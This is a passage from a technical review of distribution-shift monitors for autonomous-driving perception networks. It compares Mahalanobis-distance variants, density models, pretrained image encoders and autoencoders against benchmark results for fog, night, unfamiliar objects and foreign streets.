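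Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but a trained softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues say only that they "might" be Gaussian. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class mean and matched the softmax's accuracy. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes this result as support for the Gaussian assumption, but the support is weak because accuracy depends on the boundaries between classes, while a monitor depends on the tails of the distribution.

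Lee and colleagues trained a network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs and used pictures of house numbers as the shifted data. The table shows the share of house-number images detected when 5% of normal images trigger a false alarm.

| Score | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| Distance, last layer | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Distance, last layer, adjusted input | 92.3% | 0.983 |
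| Distance, several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Distance, several layers, adjusted input | 96.4% | 0.991 |

Much of the gain comes from two additions to the basic distance. In the first, "adjusted input", the monitor changes the image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, then scores it again. This tends to widen the gap between the scores of normal and shifted images, but it requires a backward pass through the network for every image, which is a heavy computing load in a car. The second is a weighted sum of the distances at several layers.

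The weights came from a small classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on both normal and shifted images. A carmaker rarely has examples of the shift it will meet. Lee and colleagues also tuned the monitor without shifted images, using normal images and adversarially altered copies of them. They concluded that performance held up, and it did in most of their tests, but on a network trained on 100 classes, the monitor caught 91.9% of the house-number images with the original tuning and only 41.9% with the adversarial tuning.

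### Applying the distance to a street frame

A street frame has no single class, so a driving monitor cannot use the class-conditional score unchanged. The simplest alternative is to fit one Gaussian to the pooled feature vectors of all training frames and measure each frame's distance from it. Schmidt and colleagues took the same general approach when they modeled the density of a segmenter's pooled activations.

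With segmenters and detectors, the monitor can also work more locally, computing a distance to the mean of the predicted class at each pixel or for each box. It must then combine these distances into one score for the frame, and the rule for combining them determines what it detects.

For a 2,048 × 1,024 image, a feature map with one-eighth of the resolution in each direction has 32,768 positions. If each position on a normal frame independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an extreme distance, 96% of normal frames contain at least one extreme distance. A monitor that uses the largest distance therefore needs a very high threshold, and even then it responds mainly to single objects. The share of positions whose distance exceeds a moderate limit works better for detecting whole-frame shift. Fog might raise that share from 1% to 30%, while an animal that covers 0.5% of the frame can add at most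 half a percentage point.

Averaging the features over the frame before measuring the distance can reveal even weaker changes. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 1 across pixels, but its frame average has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across normal frames. A haze that adds 0.2 to the channel at every pixel raises the mean squared distance per pixel only from 1 to 1.04, but it shifts the frame average by four of its standard deviations. However, opposite changes in different parts of the image cancel in the average.

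A monitor that scores each detected box by its distance in feature space can fail in bad weather. If fog hides every car, the detector returns no boxes and the monitor has nothing to score. A driving system would have to treat a sudden absence of boxes as a warning, but an empty country road also produces no boxes.

In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) tested per-pixel Mahalanobis distance on PSPNet, a segmenter trained on Cityscapes. To make this feasible, they added a layer that reduced the features to 32 channels, which lowered segmentation quality only from 0.672 to 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could not run the method on a larger segmenter, DeepLabV3+, because it needed too much memory. The Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence and ODIN, a variant of softmax confidence with a temperature setting, on a general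 collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, but it did worse than both on the Indian Driving Dataset.

The Indian test measured only whether each method could distinguish auto-rickshaws from cars, so it shows little about whole-frame shift. Angus and colleagues restricted the test to this comparison because Indian buildings, roads and other known classes already received higher uncertainty scores than their German counterparts. This increase interfered with a test of single objects, but it is the effect a whole-frame monitor is meant to detect. U3HS showed the opposite effect, with lower average uncertainty on Indian streets. Angus and colleagues attribute the generally weak pixel-level results to shadows, occlusion and distant objects, which disturb individual pixels without making the whole image unusual.

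Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated normal from shifted images better than the last layer did. Early layers respond to edges, colour and texture, so they are a natural choice for detecting noise, blur or a new camera. Later layers respond more to content. The formula does not depend on the sensor. A lidar network that sorts points into a grid also produces channel maps that a monitor can pool, but many grid cells are empty, so the averages depend on how many cells contain points. A monitor fitted on narrow streets could then flag an open field as a shift.

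### Estimating a large covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for d channels has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 131,328 for 512 channels and almost 1.2 million for 1,536. If the training frames don't outnumber the channels, the matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. A channel that never varies in training causes the same problem.

Even with enough frames to invert the matrix, the distance is biased. For Gaussian features, the average squared distance of the training frames themselves is about d, but for a new normal frame it is about

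d · (n − 1) / (n − d − 2).

With 512 channels and 3,000 training frames, the average squared distance of new normal frames is 618 instead of 512. The standard deviation is only about 32 if the covariance is known exactly, so a threshold set on the training frames would flag almost every new frame. With 1,000 training frames, the average rises to about 1,050. Engineers should therefore set the threshold on held-out frames, preferably from separate drives, because neighbouring video frames are very similar.

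Shrinkage reduces the error by mixing S with a simpler matrix, such as one that keeps the variances and sets all the correlations to zero. Another option is to keep only the directions in which the training data vary most, but this can remove the evidence of a shift. In the two-channel example, the main direction runs through (1, 1), so the more unusual frame, (2, −2), projects onto the mean and would get a distance of zero.

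### Pixel distances on four driving datasets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) asked whether rejecting pixels with large Mahalanobis distances makes a segmenter's remaining output more reliable, in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They trained PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, one with a small MobileNet encoder and one with a larger ResNet encoder, on Cityscapes. They then tested all three on Cityscapes, KITTI-360 (from Karlsruhe), A2D2 (from southern Germany) and BDD100K (from the United States and Israel).

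They computed distances on the segmenter's output, a vector of 19 class probabilities per pixel, rather than on hidden features. For each class, they fitted a mean and a separate covariance to up to a million correctly classified training pixels. A pixel keeps its prediction if its distance from the predicted class is below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of labelled pixels that keep their prediction. *Risk* is one minus the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area.

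Henriksson and colleagues used an example safety requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. In the table, the IoU is for the unfiltered output, and the AUC measures how well the distance separates correct from incorrect pixels.

| Test images | IoU, three networks | AUC | Coverage at 15% risk: PSPNet / MobileNet / ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 99% / 98% / 99% |
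| KITTI-360, training part | 72–76% | 0.73–0.80 | 95% / 62% / 98% |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 86% / 46% / 93% |
| A2D2 | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.3% / 0% / 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | 0.1% / 0.1% / 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | 0.2% / 0% / 0.1% |

On KITTI-360, discarding some pixels usually brings the risk down to the required level, but on BDD100K reaching that level would mean discarding nearly the whole image. The best network on BDD100K could keep half of the pixels only if the permitted risk rose to 28.6%. The distance is worst at separating correct from incorrect pixels on the data where the networks make the most mistakes. For PSPNet, a stricter threshold even increased the risk on several test sets.

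Differences in labelling account for some of the decline. A2D2 divides some broad classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and Henriksson and colleagues suspect that this hurt the results. BDD100K uses the same classes as Cityscapes but has different cameras, some of which don't face straight ahead.

This is a pixel-level method, and the study reports no alarm rate for frames. It judges an entire collection to be in-distribution if some threshold meets the requirement, which takes labels that a moving car does not have. It also sets 60 thresholds for each image, between that image's smallest and largest distance. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible on the road and say that it shows the method at its best. Setting thresholds per image also removes the signal that a whole-frame monitor needs. If fog increased every distance in an image by the same amount, the thresholds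 would increase with them and the coverage would not change. A frame monitor built on these distances would need fixed thresholds taken from normal driving.

The study helps interpret the alarms that Hashemi and colleagues' interval monitor raised on every KITTI and A2D2 frame. The segmenters in this study lost only 5 to 10 percentage points of IoU on KITTI-360, but 12 to 27 points on A2D2. The networks and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that many of the KITTI alarms would have interrupted a system that was still working reasonably well.

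### Neighbours, mixtures and flows

The Gaussian assumes that the training features form a single elliptical cloud. A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids any assumption about shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores the training vectors and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest one:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z is the feature vector divided by its length, as *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) specifies. The method assumes that shifted inputs land far from the training vectors and that Euclidean distance in this space is meaningful. It handles correlation without a covariance matrix. In the two-channel example before normalization, the stored vectors lie along the diagonal, so (2, 2) has close neighbours and (2, −2) does not.

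The monitor has to search the stored vectors for every frame, and a million vectors of 512 numbers take up about 2 GB at four bytes per number. Video also makes k hard to choose. If k is smaller than the number of near-identical frames from one moment of a drive, a single odd moment in the training data is enough to make similar frames look normal.

A score that avoids the Gaussian assumption can detect shift less well than one that makes it. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared scores on 44 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the nearest-neighbour score missed an average of 48.9% of shifted images, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 42.5%.

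A *Gaussian mixture* lies between these two approaches. It models the data as several Gaussian clouds, each with a weight πₖ, a mean and a covariance:

p(v) = Σ πₖ · N(v; μₖ, Sₖ), summed over all clouds k.

The score is −log p(v). Pooled street frames could form separate clouds for motorways, city streets and tunnels. A single Gaussian fitted to these frames would put its mean in the empty space between the clouds and treat that space as the most normal. A mixture of Gaussians could model the clouds separately without any labels, but it leaves fewer frames for estimating each covariance. Ten Gaussians fitted to 3,000 frames have an average of 300 frames each, too few to estimate an invertible 512 × 512 covariance matrix, so they must share a covariance or have a simpler shape. Müller and Hein note that mixtures have worked on small image collections when researchers also changed how they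 trained the network. Attempts to add mixtures to existing ImageNet classifiers have so far failed.

A *normalizing flow* learns the shape of the distribution. It is an invertible network g that turns feature vectors into vectors u = g(v) that follow a standard Gaussian. The density of the original vector is then

log p(v) = log N(g(v); 0, I) + log |det ∂g/∂v|,

where the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses space around v. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to the simplest case, in which g subtracts the mean and rescales by the covariance. A more flexible flow can follow curved clouds. It assumes that a smooth, invertible map can turn the feature distribution into a Gaussian, which suits well-separated clouds poorly, because the flow tends to leave thin bridges of density between them. Its flexibility also makes it easier to overfit a few thousand correlated frames.

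A frame can have high density and still be atypical. In a Gaussian with 512 dimensions, nearly all normal frames have a squared distance from the mean between about 420 and 600. A vector at the mean has a squared distance of zero and therefore the highest density, but almost no training frame comes near it. A shift that pulls the features towards the mean therefore makes frames look more normal. An additional alarm for unusually small distances can catch such cases.

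### Feature collapse

A distance or density computed from the features cannot detect a change that the features do not preserve. *Feature collapse* occurs when the network maps different inputs to nearly the same activations. Training encourages this to some extent, because a detector should return the same boxes whether a car is red or blue.

Sometimes the collapse is harmless. If the whole output depends on one layer, and that layer's activations are the same in haze and in clear air, the boxes are the same too. An alarm would then help to enforce the operational design domain but would do nothing for the accuracy of the boxes. (With pooled features this reasoning is less secure, because the averages can match while the underlying maps differ.)

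In other cases the collapse is itself the error. In one of Angus and colleagues' examples, both segmenters labelled an auto-rickshaw as a car, and its uncertainty score was similar to those of the actual cars in the scene. In another, the network labelled a flooded road as road and the score stayed low. Reading earlier layers can help because they have discarded less information. Researchers can also train the network with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. This helps keep different inputs apart when the network also has connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. A team that receives a finished driving network would have to retrain it to make this change.

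### Heavy tails and vector length

Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some classifiers and poorly on others. One network, SwinV2-B, classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its distance score missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a cleaned set of images from unknown classes. The distance score for a vision transformer with lower accuracy, 84.5%, missed only 31.3%.

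The difference came from how the features were distributed. If a high-dimensional vector follows a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, its length should stay close to √(trace(S) + ‖μ‖²), where the trace is the sum of the variances. The vision transformer's features roughly fit this pattern. SwinV2-B's features varied much more in length, had heavier tails, and differed more in spread between classes, so one shared covariance fitted them badly.

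The score then depended mostly on vector length. In SwinV2-B, long vectors received large distances and short vectors small ones, whether the image was normal or shifted. Black or single-colour images produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the monitor often classified them as normal. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple artificial images like these and counted a test as failed if the monitor missed more than about 10% of the images. On three networks, the monitor failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests. In a car, it might likewise miss a covered lens or a view washed out by dense fog.

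Dimming, which on-off patterns and boxes can also miss, illustrates the problem. The average squared distance of normal frames is d. If dimming halves every activation, it becomes

¼ · (μᵀS⁻¹μ + d).

This exceeds d only if μᵀS⁻¹μ is greater than 3d. If the channels are independent and all have the same ratio of mean to standard deviation, that ratio must be at least 1.7. Below that, the dimmed frames look more normal than the originals.

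Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distance. It lowered the average miss rate over the 44 classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all three networks passed all 17 tests with artificial images. Of the 44 classifiers, 41 improved, and two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

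The repair needs no classes, so it also works on pooled street features. But like the length-normalized boxes of Yahiaoui and colleagues, the repaired monitor can't detect dimming that scales all activations equally, which the original monitor sometimes caught. It can still detect the blank images, because their feature vectors are unusual in direction as well as length. An engineer who wants to detect changes in exposure could monitor the vector's length separately, with an upper and a lower limit.

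Two other repairs depend more heavily on classes. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) addresses shifted inputs that closely resemble the training data, which the ordinary distance often fails to detect. Its *relative Mahalanobis distance* takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. Deviations that are equally unusual under both models largely cancel, leaving those relevant to class membership. On Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, the method lowered the average miss rate only from 42.5% to 41.8%. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the method becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. A frame monitor with neither classes nor clusters to replace them cannot use it, because the two Gaussians are identical and every score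 is zero.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to all the classes. A normal image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances have a high variance. A shifted image tends to be fairly far from every mean, which gives a lower variance. MahaVar starts from Mahalanobis++ and subtracts a multiple α of this variance from the nearest-class distance. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the results were:

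| Score | Shifted images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 62.9% | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 47.4% | 0.878 |
| MahaVar | 44.7% | 0.886 |

The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 0.599, so it is useful only as a correction. Kim and Yoon attribute the effect to *neural collapse*, in which the features of each class tend to contract around their mean late in training while the class means spread evenly apart. This arrangement needs at least C − 1 feature dimensions for C classes. The gain in AUROC was about 0.012 on the two networks with more dimensions than classes, and 0.003 on the one with fewer. The method also needs a validation set of shifted images to choose α.

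A segmenter with 19 classes easily meets the condition on dimensions, so MahaVar could score individual pixels or boxes. It is less suited to a pooled frame, because an ordinary street scene contains road, cars, buildings and sky at once, and there is no reason to expect its average vector to lie close to the mean of one class and far from the rest. All the results for Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar come from image classification, and the gains may not carry over to street scenes.

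### Shifts between classes and beyond them

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, tested whether one score can handle different kinds of gradual shift. None of their data came from driving, but the shifts kept the same set of labels while the inputs changed, as weather and light do on the road. They trained three two-class networks:

- One network predicted gender from photographs of 26-year-olds and then received progressively younger faces.
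- Another judged whether book reviews from 2005 were positive or negative and then received reviews from later years, up to 2014.
- The last predicted gender from X-rays of hands and then received copies with altered brightness.

Softmax confidence and ODIN detected the younger faces, but the Mahalanobis distance did not. Only the Mahalanobis distance detected the newer reviews. The other two methods scored below chance on them because the network became more confident as the reviews became newer. All three methods detected the changes in X-ray brightness.

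Plots of the features explain the pattern. Younger faces moved into the space between the two classes, where confidence is low but some training data are always nearby. Newer reviews moved away from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. The altered X-rays moved towards the boundary and away from the training data. Park and colleagues conclude that none of the three scores suits every shift, and they propose extra training terms that help the Mahalanobis distance detect shifts into the space between classes.

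For driving, the result supports using a distance together with a measure of output confidence, since each covers a region the other misses. The brightness test is the closest to a road condition, and its result is encouraging, but its X-rays differ little from one another apart from the patient's hand. Street images vary far more in normal use, so the same change in brightness would stand out less.

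A distance that detects a shift may still correlate only weakly with how much the predictions worsen. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) measured the rank correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the prediction loss on nine combinations of task and dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that the distance ranks inputs exactly by loss. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.08 for a network that predicted the engine power of a cargo ship to 0.49 for one that analysed photographs of faces. The three image classifiers had correlations between 0.32 and 0.40.

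## Using a separate pretrained encoder as the monitor

A distance or density monitor on the driving network's activations can use only the image information that remains in them. An engineer can avoid this limit by also sending each frame to a general-purpose image encoder pretrained on a large and varied set of images. The engineer leaves the encoder unchanged and fits the model of normal to its feature vectors for the driving network's training frames. The driving network's activations do not affect the score.

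### What each choice can detect

The driving network already computes its own activations, so obtaining them for a monitor takes almost no extra computation. Its output also depends on them. If a software fault swaps two colour channels in the driving network's input, its activations change, but a separate encoder with its own preprocessing still receives a normal street image and cannot detect the fault.

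A driving network's own activations can miss a shift because of feature collapse, which removes the information that would reveal it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and shifted images from four ImageNet networks, and on the harder sets even that could not separate the two. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better. The argument also applies mostly to new kinds of object, because fog that changes a segmenter's output must also change its activations.

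A general encoder has learned many more distinctions than the driving network, so it is less likely to have discarded the relevant one. But Li and colleagues found that irrelevant feature directions can hide a shift from the Mahalanobis distance, and a richer encoder does not solve this. Keeping only the directions that best separated a given shifted set from normal images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one shifted set made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance. An encoder may therefore register fog and still give a foggy frame a normal distance, because the ordinary variation between streets is larger.

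A separate encoder also suits a carmaker that buys its perception network from a supplier and cannot read the network's internal layers. The carmaker still needs the supplier's training images, or a close substitute, to fit the model of normal inputs, and the supplier may be just as reluctant to share those images.

### Four encoder families and five models of normal

The most thorough test on road images is the benchmark by Keser and colleagues. They compared 19 encoders from four families:

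- CLIP learned to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions.
- DINO learned from ImageNet without labels.
- DINOv2 extends DINO's method to a collection of 142 million images.
- Grounding DINO learned to find objects that a text describes. Only its image encoder, a Swin transformer, takes part in the test.

They fitted five models of normal data to each encoder's features for the Cityscapes training images. The first two score a new vector by its average cosine similarity to all training vectors and by its cosine similarity to their mean. The third, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the training data and scores a new vector by which side of the boundary it falls on and how far away it is. The last two are a Gaussian mixture and a normalizing flow.

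Keser and colleagues consider the first method too slow for real-time use because it compares each frame with every training image. It doesn't have to. The average cosine can be rewritten as

(1/n) · Σ cos(f, fᵢ) = (f / ‖f‖) · u,  with u = (1/n) · Σ fᵢ / ‖fᵢ‖,

so an engineer can compute u once and then needs a single dot product per frame. The first two methods differ only in whether they normalize the training vectors before averaging them, which explains why their results are so similar.

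The best model of normal frames depends on the encoder. The table shows the FPR95, here the percentage of shifted frames accepted as normal, for two encoders on two sets of street images with unfamiliar objects. Lost and Found contains real obstacles on German roads. In the synthetic set, a generative model painted objects into Cityscapes images.

| Model of normal | CLIP, real objects | CLIP, synthetic | Grounding DINO, real objects | Grounding DINO, synthetic |
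|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 24% | 54% | 47% | 83% |
| Similarity to mean | 27% | 54% | 52% | 82% |
| One-class SVM | 24% | 54% | 54% | 85% |
| Gaussian mixture | 23% | 53% | 32% | 58% |
| Normalizing flow | 37% | 43% | 16% | 2% |

The flow is the worst choice for real objects with CLIP, but with Grounding DINO it turns a nearly useless monitor for synthetic objects into an almost perfect one. An engineer could not have predicted this without shifted images to test on. The headline results are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 95 combinations of encoder and model, chosen on the same test sets that produced the scores.

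The 2% figure also needs a control, because the generative model may have left traces across the whole image that a flow can detect regardless of the object added. Passing images through the same generator without adding an unfamiliar object would show whether this happened, but the benchmark includes no such test.

### Fog, night, rain and snow

The next table compares one encoder from each family, each used with a normalizing flow. The synthetic images are altered copies of Cityscapes images. The real ones come from ACDC, a collection that pairs each bad-weather or night image with a clear image of the same place.

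| Shifted frames accepted as normal | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog, lighter | 67% | 52% | 83% | 36% |
| Synthetic fog, heavier | 21% | 9% | 54% | 0% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 47% | 33% | 80% | 5% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 4% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Real fog | 4% | 35% | 46% | 8% |
| Real night | 23% | 27% | 31% | 2% |
| Real rain | 22% | 58% | 58% | 35% |
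| Real snow | 3% | 34% | 28% | 4% |

The published version of the paper lists Cityscapes as the normal data for the ACDC tests, but the supplement to the longer version lists ACDC's own clear-weather images. If the supplement is right, a change of camera or country cannot explain the results in the last four rows, so they are better evidence about weather than a comparison between two datasets would be.

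Grounding DINO detected all of the heavier fog, while DINOv2 missed more than half of it, even though this DINOv2 encoder produces twice as many numbers per image. A larger or more general encoder is therefore not necessarily a better monitor. DINOv2's features may well represent fog, but if so, the flow did not detect it.

DINOv2's training data includes both Cityscapes and ACDC, which complicates the comparison. Keser and colleagues argue that this overlap did not inflate their results, since their best scores came from CLIP and Grounding DINO. That is reasonable for those two encoders, but overlap can also lower a score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose shifted set included a class from the training data. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. That case involved labelled classes, which DINOv2 did not use, so the same effect may not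 apply, but the possibility makes DINOv2's weak results hard to interpret.

Grounding DINO caught every image with raindrops on the lens but missed 35% of those with real rain. According to the supplement, the ACDC rain images mostly show wet roads and moisture after the rain has stopped. Keser and colleagues suggest that the encoders respond more to changes at the sensor, such as drops on the lens, than to changes in the scene, such as a wet road. This explanation fits the rain results but not all of CLIP's results, since CLIP missed 47% of the lens flares and only 3% of the snow. A wet road may be a smaller visual change than snow, but it can still matter to a segmenter because reflections can look like objects or lane markings.

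Frames from another country were much easier to detect. In the longer version, the CLIP and Grounding DINO encoders with a flow classified none of the Indian Driving Dataset images as normal.

### Comparison with ImageNet encoders and the driving network

To test whether the encoder's training data matters, Keser and colleagues fitted the same models of normal data to networks of the same design trained only on ImageNet. They also applied seven existing methods to a DeepLabV3+ segmenter trained on Cityscapes. The table shows two of these methods, nearest-neighbour distance and GradNorm. GradNorm compares the network's output with equal probabilities for all classes and measures the size of the resulting gradients.

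| Shifted frames accepted as normal | Real objects | Synthetic objects | Heavier fog | Raindrops on lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter, nearest neighbours | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Segmenter, GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, flow | 63% | 74% | 25% | 12% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, flow | 52% | 57% | 53% | 16% |
| ImageNet Swin-B, flow | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B, flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

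(The last figure is 0% in the benchmark's main weather results and 2% in this comparison.)

ImageNet training is enough for much of the weather detection. The ImageNet ResNet-50 missed less than half as much fog as CLIP's ResNet-50. Both CLIP and Grounding DINO did better than their ImageNet counterparts on unfamiliar objects, probably because captions and object descriptions refer to many more kinds of thing. For Grounding DINO, the difference may not come from training data alone, because Keser and colleagues combined features from the last three layers of its encoder, and earlier layers can help with fog and blur.

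They conclude that separate encoders outperform existing methods. However, GradNorm, which uses only the driving network, almost matched the best encoder on fog and raindrops, a strong result for a monitor of whole-frame weather changes. It did worse than chance on synthetic objects, with an AUROC of 0.45.

The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, a mixture model or flow fitted to the segmenter's own pooled activations, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the separate encoder rather than from the better model of normal frames. Schmidt and colleagues' near-perfect result with a density model inside a segmenter suggests that the better model could account for much of it. However, their result came from Indian streets, which are an easy test, and the approach might do worse on light fog or wet roads.

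### The filtering test

A monitor with a separate encoder is fitted to the driving network's training images, but it doesn't use what the network learned from them. To test whether its score is still related to the network's errors, Keser and colleagues fitted a flow to Grounding DINO's features for Cityscapes and ranked the Indian Driving Dataset images by their likelihood under it. They then tested three Cityscapes-trained segmenters on the images most like Cityscapes. The figures are IoU in percent, averaged over the classes.

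| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Top 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Top 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Top 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

All three segmenters improved at every step, so the ranking carries information about errors. Because the ranking was the same for all three, it must reflect a difficulty they share rather than a weakness of one network. If an engineer made one segmenter robust to fog and left another unchanged, the encoder would give both the same warning, unless the engineer also added foggy images to the model of normal.

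Some of the gain may come from the mix of classes in the remaining images. Suppose a segmenter finds 80% of a class's pixels and wrongly assigns 1% of all other pixels to that class. If the class covers 1% of the image area, its IoU is 40%. If it covers 2%, the IoU rises to 54% with the same error rates. The share of a class's pixels labelled correctly does not depend on class frequency in this way. For the ResNet-50 segmenter, the average of this share across classes rose only from 62.84% to 65.19%.

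The test also provides little evidence of how well the monitor would work as an alarm. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, the same monitor rejects almost every Indian image, including the quarter with the best segmentation. A more useful test would mix German and Indian images, apply one fixed threshold, and compare the result with a ranking by the segmenter's own uncertainty.

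### Computing cost and fixed thresholds

Keser and colleagues timed the encoders on full-resolution Cityscapes images, running them on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor. CLIP's ResNet-50 processed 63.7 images per second, the largest DINOv2 encoder 35.3, and Grounding DINO's Swin-B 16.3. A car with six cameras at ten frames per second would need nearly four of these processors to run Swin-B on every frame. The smaller Swin-T processed 26.7 images per second and did as well as Swin-B on real objects, but it missed 20% of the synthetic objects, compared with 2% for Swin-B.

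The monitor does not have to check every frame, because fog and nightfall develop slowly. Checking each of the six cameras once a second would take about 37% of one A40, but it would delay detection by up to a second when the car enters a tunnel or mud hits the lens. Engineers can also shrink the images, although this may remove the faint blur or noise they want to detect.

A threshold set on one dataset may not work on another, even if the encoder is unchanged. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested this with surveillance video, fitting models of normal footage to features from CLIP, DINOv2 and two other pretrained networks on one dataset, then scoring frames from the others. The thresholds failed to transfer, partly because the share of abnormal frames varied from 5.9% to 82% between datasets. The problem may be larger or smaller in a car, since surveillance cameras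 usually watch a single scene, but a manufacturer that changes cameras should expect to set the threshold again.

### Encoders that can name the condition

CLIP and Grounding DINO were also trained on text, which the benchmark doesn't use. Keser and colleagues suggest that text could help describe a shift, so that an alarm might indicate fog instead of just a low likelihood. Hodge and colleagues describe a simpler use of CLIP, in which researchers cluster its image features and flag any image outside all the clusters, without identifying the kind of shift.

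In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) ask vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to identify road conditions directly. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs and weather, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo. The best prompts gave the model definitions, asked for intermediate reasoning, and divided the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs.

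This approach compares the frame with a written design domain, so it doesn't need the driving network's training images. It could detect that a motorway-only car is in a city centre, which a shift monitor can miss, but it could miss an unfamiliar camera fault that the design domain doesn't mention.

The evidence for using it as an alarm is thin. Ünal and colleagues gave each of their 2,320 images a single label and measured only how often the model named it, so a model that reported fog in every image would score perfectly on the fog images. Only 120 of the images represent weather concepts, and most of the collection shows daytime scenes. They measured false detections in a second test on Mapillary Vistas, a street-image dataset, but that test concerned locating individual elements in the image. The models are also large. Molmo, which they describe as a smaller model, has 72 billion parameters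 in the version they used, so running it occasionally in a car is more plausible than running it on every frame.

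## Reconstruction error as a sign of novelty

An encoder pretrained on internet images represents many things that matter little on the road. An *autoencoder*, by contrast, is a companion network that engineers train only on normal driving frames and only to copy its input.

It has two halves. The encoder f compresses a frame x into a short list of numbers, the code z = f(x). The decoder g expands the code into an image x′ = g(z) of the original size. The code has far fewer numbers than the image, so the network cannot simply pass the pixels through. Training adjusts both halves to make the copies of the training frames as accurate as possible. For a frame W pixels wide and H pixels high with C colour channels, the usual score is

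e(x) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)², summed over all pixels and channels.

The *reconstruction error* is the difference between an autoencoder's input and its copy of that input. It is used as a sign of novelty on the premise that the code only has room for the ways in which training frames differ from one another, so the autoencoder will copy familiar frames well and unfamiliar ones badly. However, training only lowers the error on normal frames, and nothing in it raises the error on others.

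### Plain fog and busy streets

Some unfamiliar frames are easy to reconstruct. If an autoencoder reproduces the average colour of every small patch exactly but loses the detail inside it, its reconstruction error is the variance of the pixel values within patches, which is low for any frame with little fine detail, even an unfamiliar one.

| Frame | Standard deviation within a patch | Reconstruction error |
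|---|---|---|
| Tree-lined street, clear | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| The same street in fog that halves the contrast | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Motorway, clear | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The reconstruction error for the foggy frame is a quarter of the error for the clear one, because leaves and branches produce more error than fog does. Any threshold low enough to flag the foggy frame would therefore also flag the clear one.

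Fog can lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and this effect doesn't depend on patches. A simple model of fog replaces each pixel x with t·x + (1 − t)·a, where a is the grey of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. An autoencoder without non-linear steps reconstructs a blend of two images as the same blend of their reconstructions. If it reconstructs plain grey perfectly, the squared error of the foggy frame is therefore t² times that of the clear frame. Dusk works the same way, with black in place of grey. Real autoencoders are non-linear, so the effect of fog on their error has to be measured. One with a very short code may be unable to reproduce plain grey, in which case fog produces a large error.

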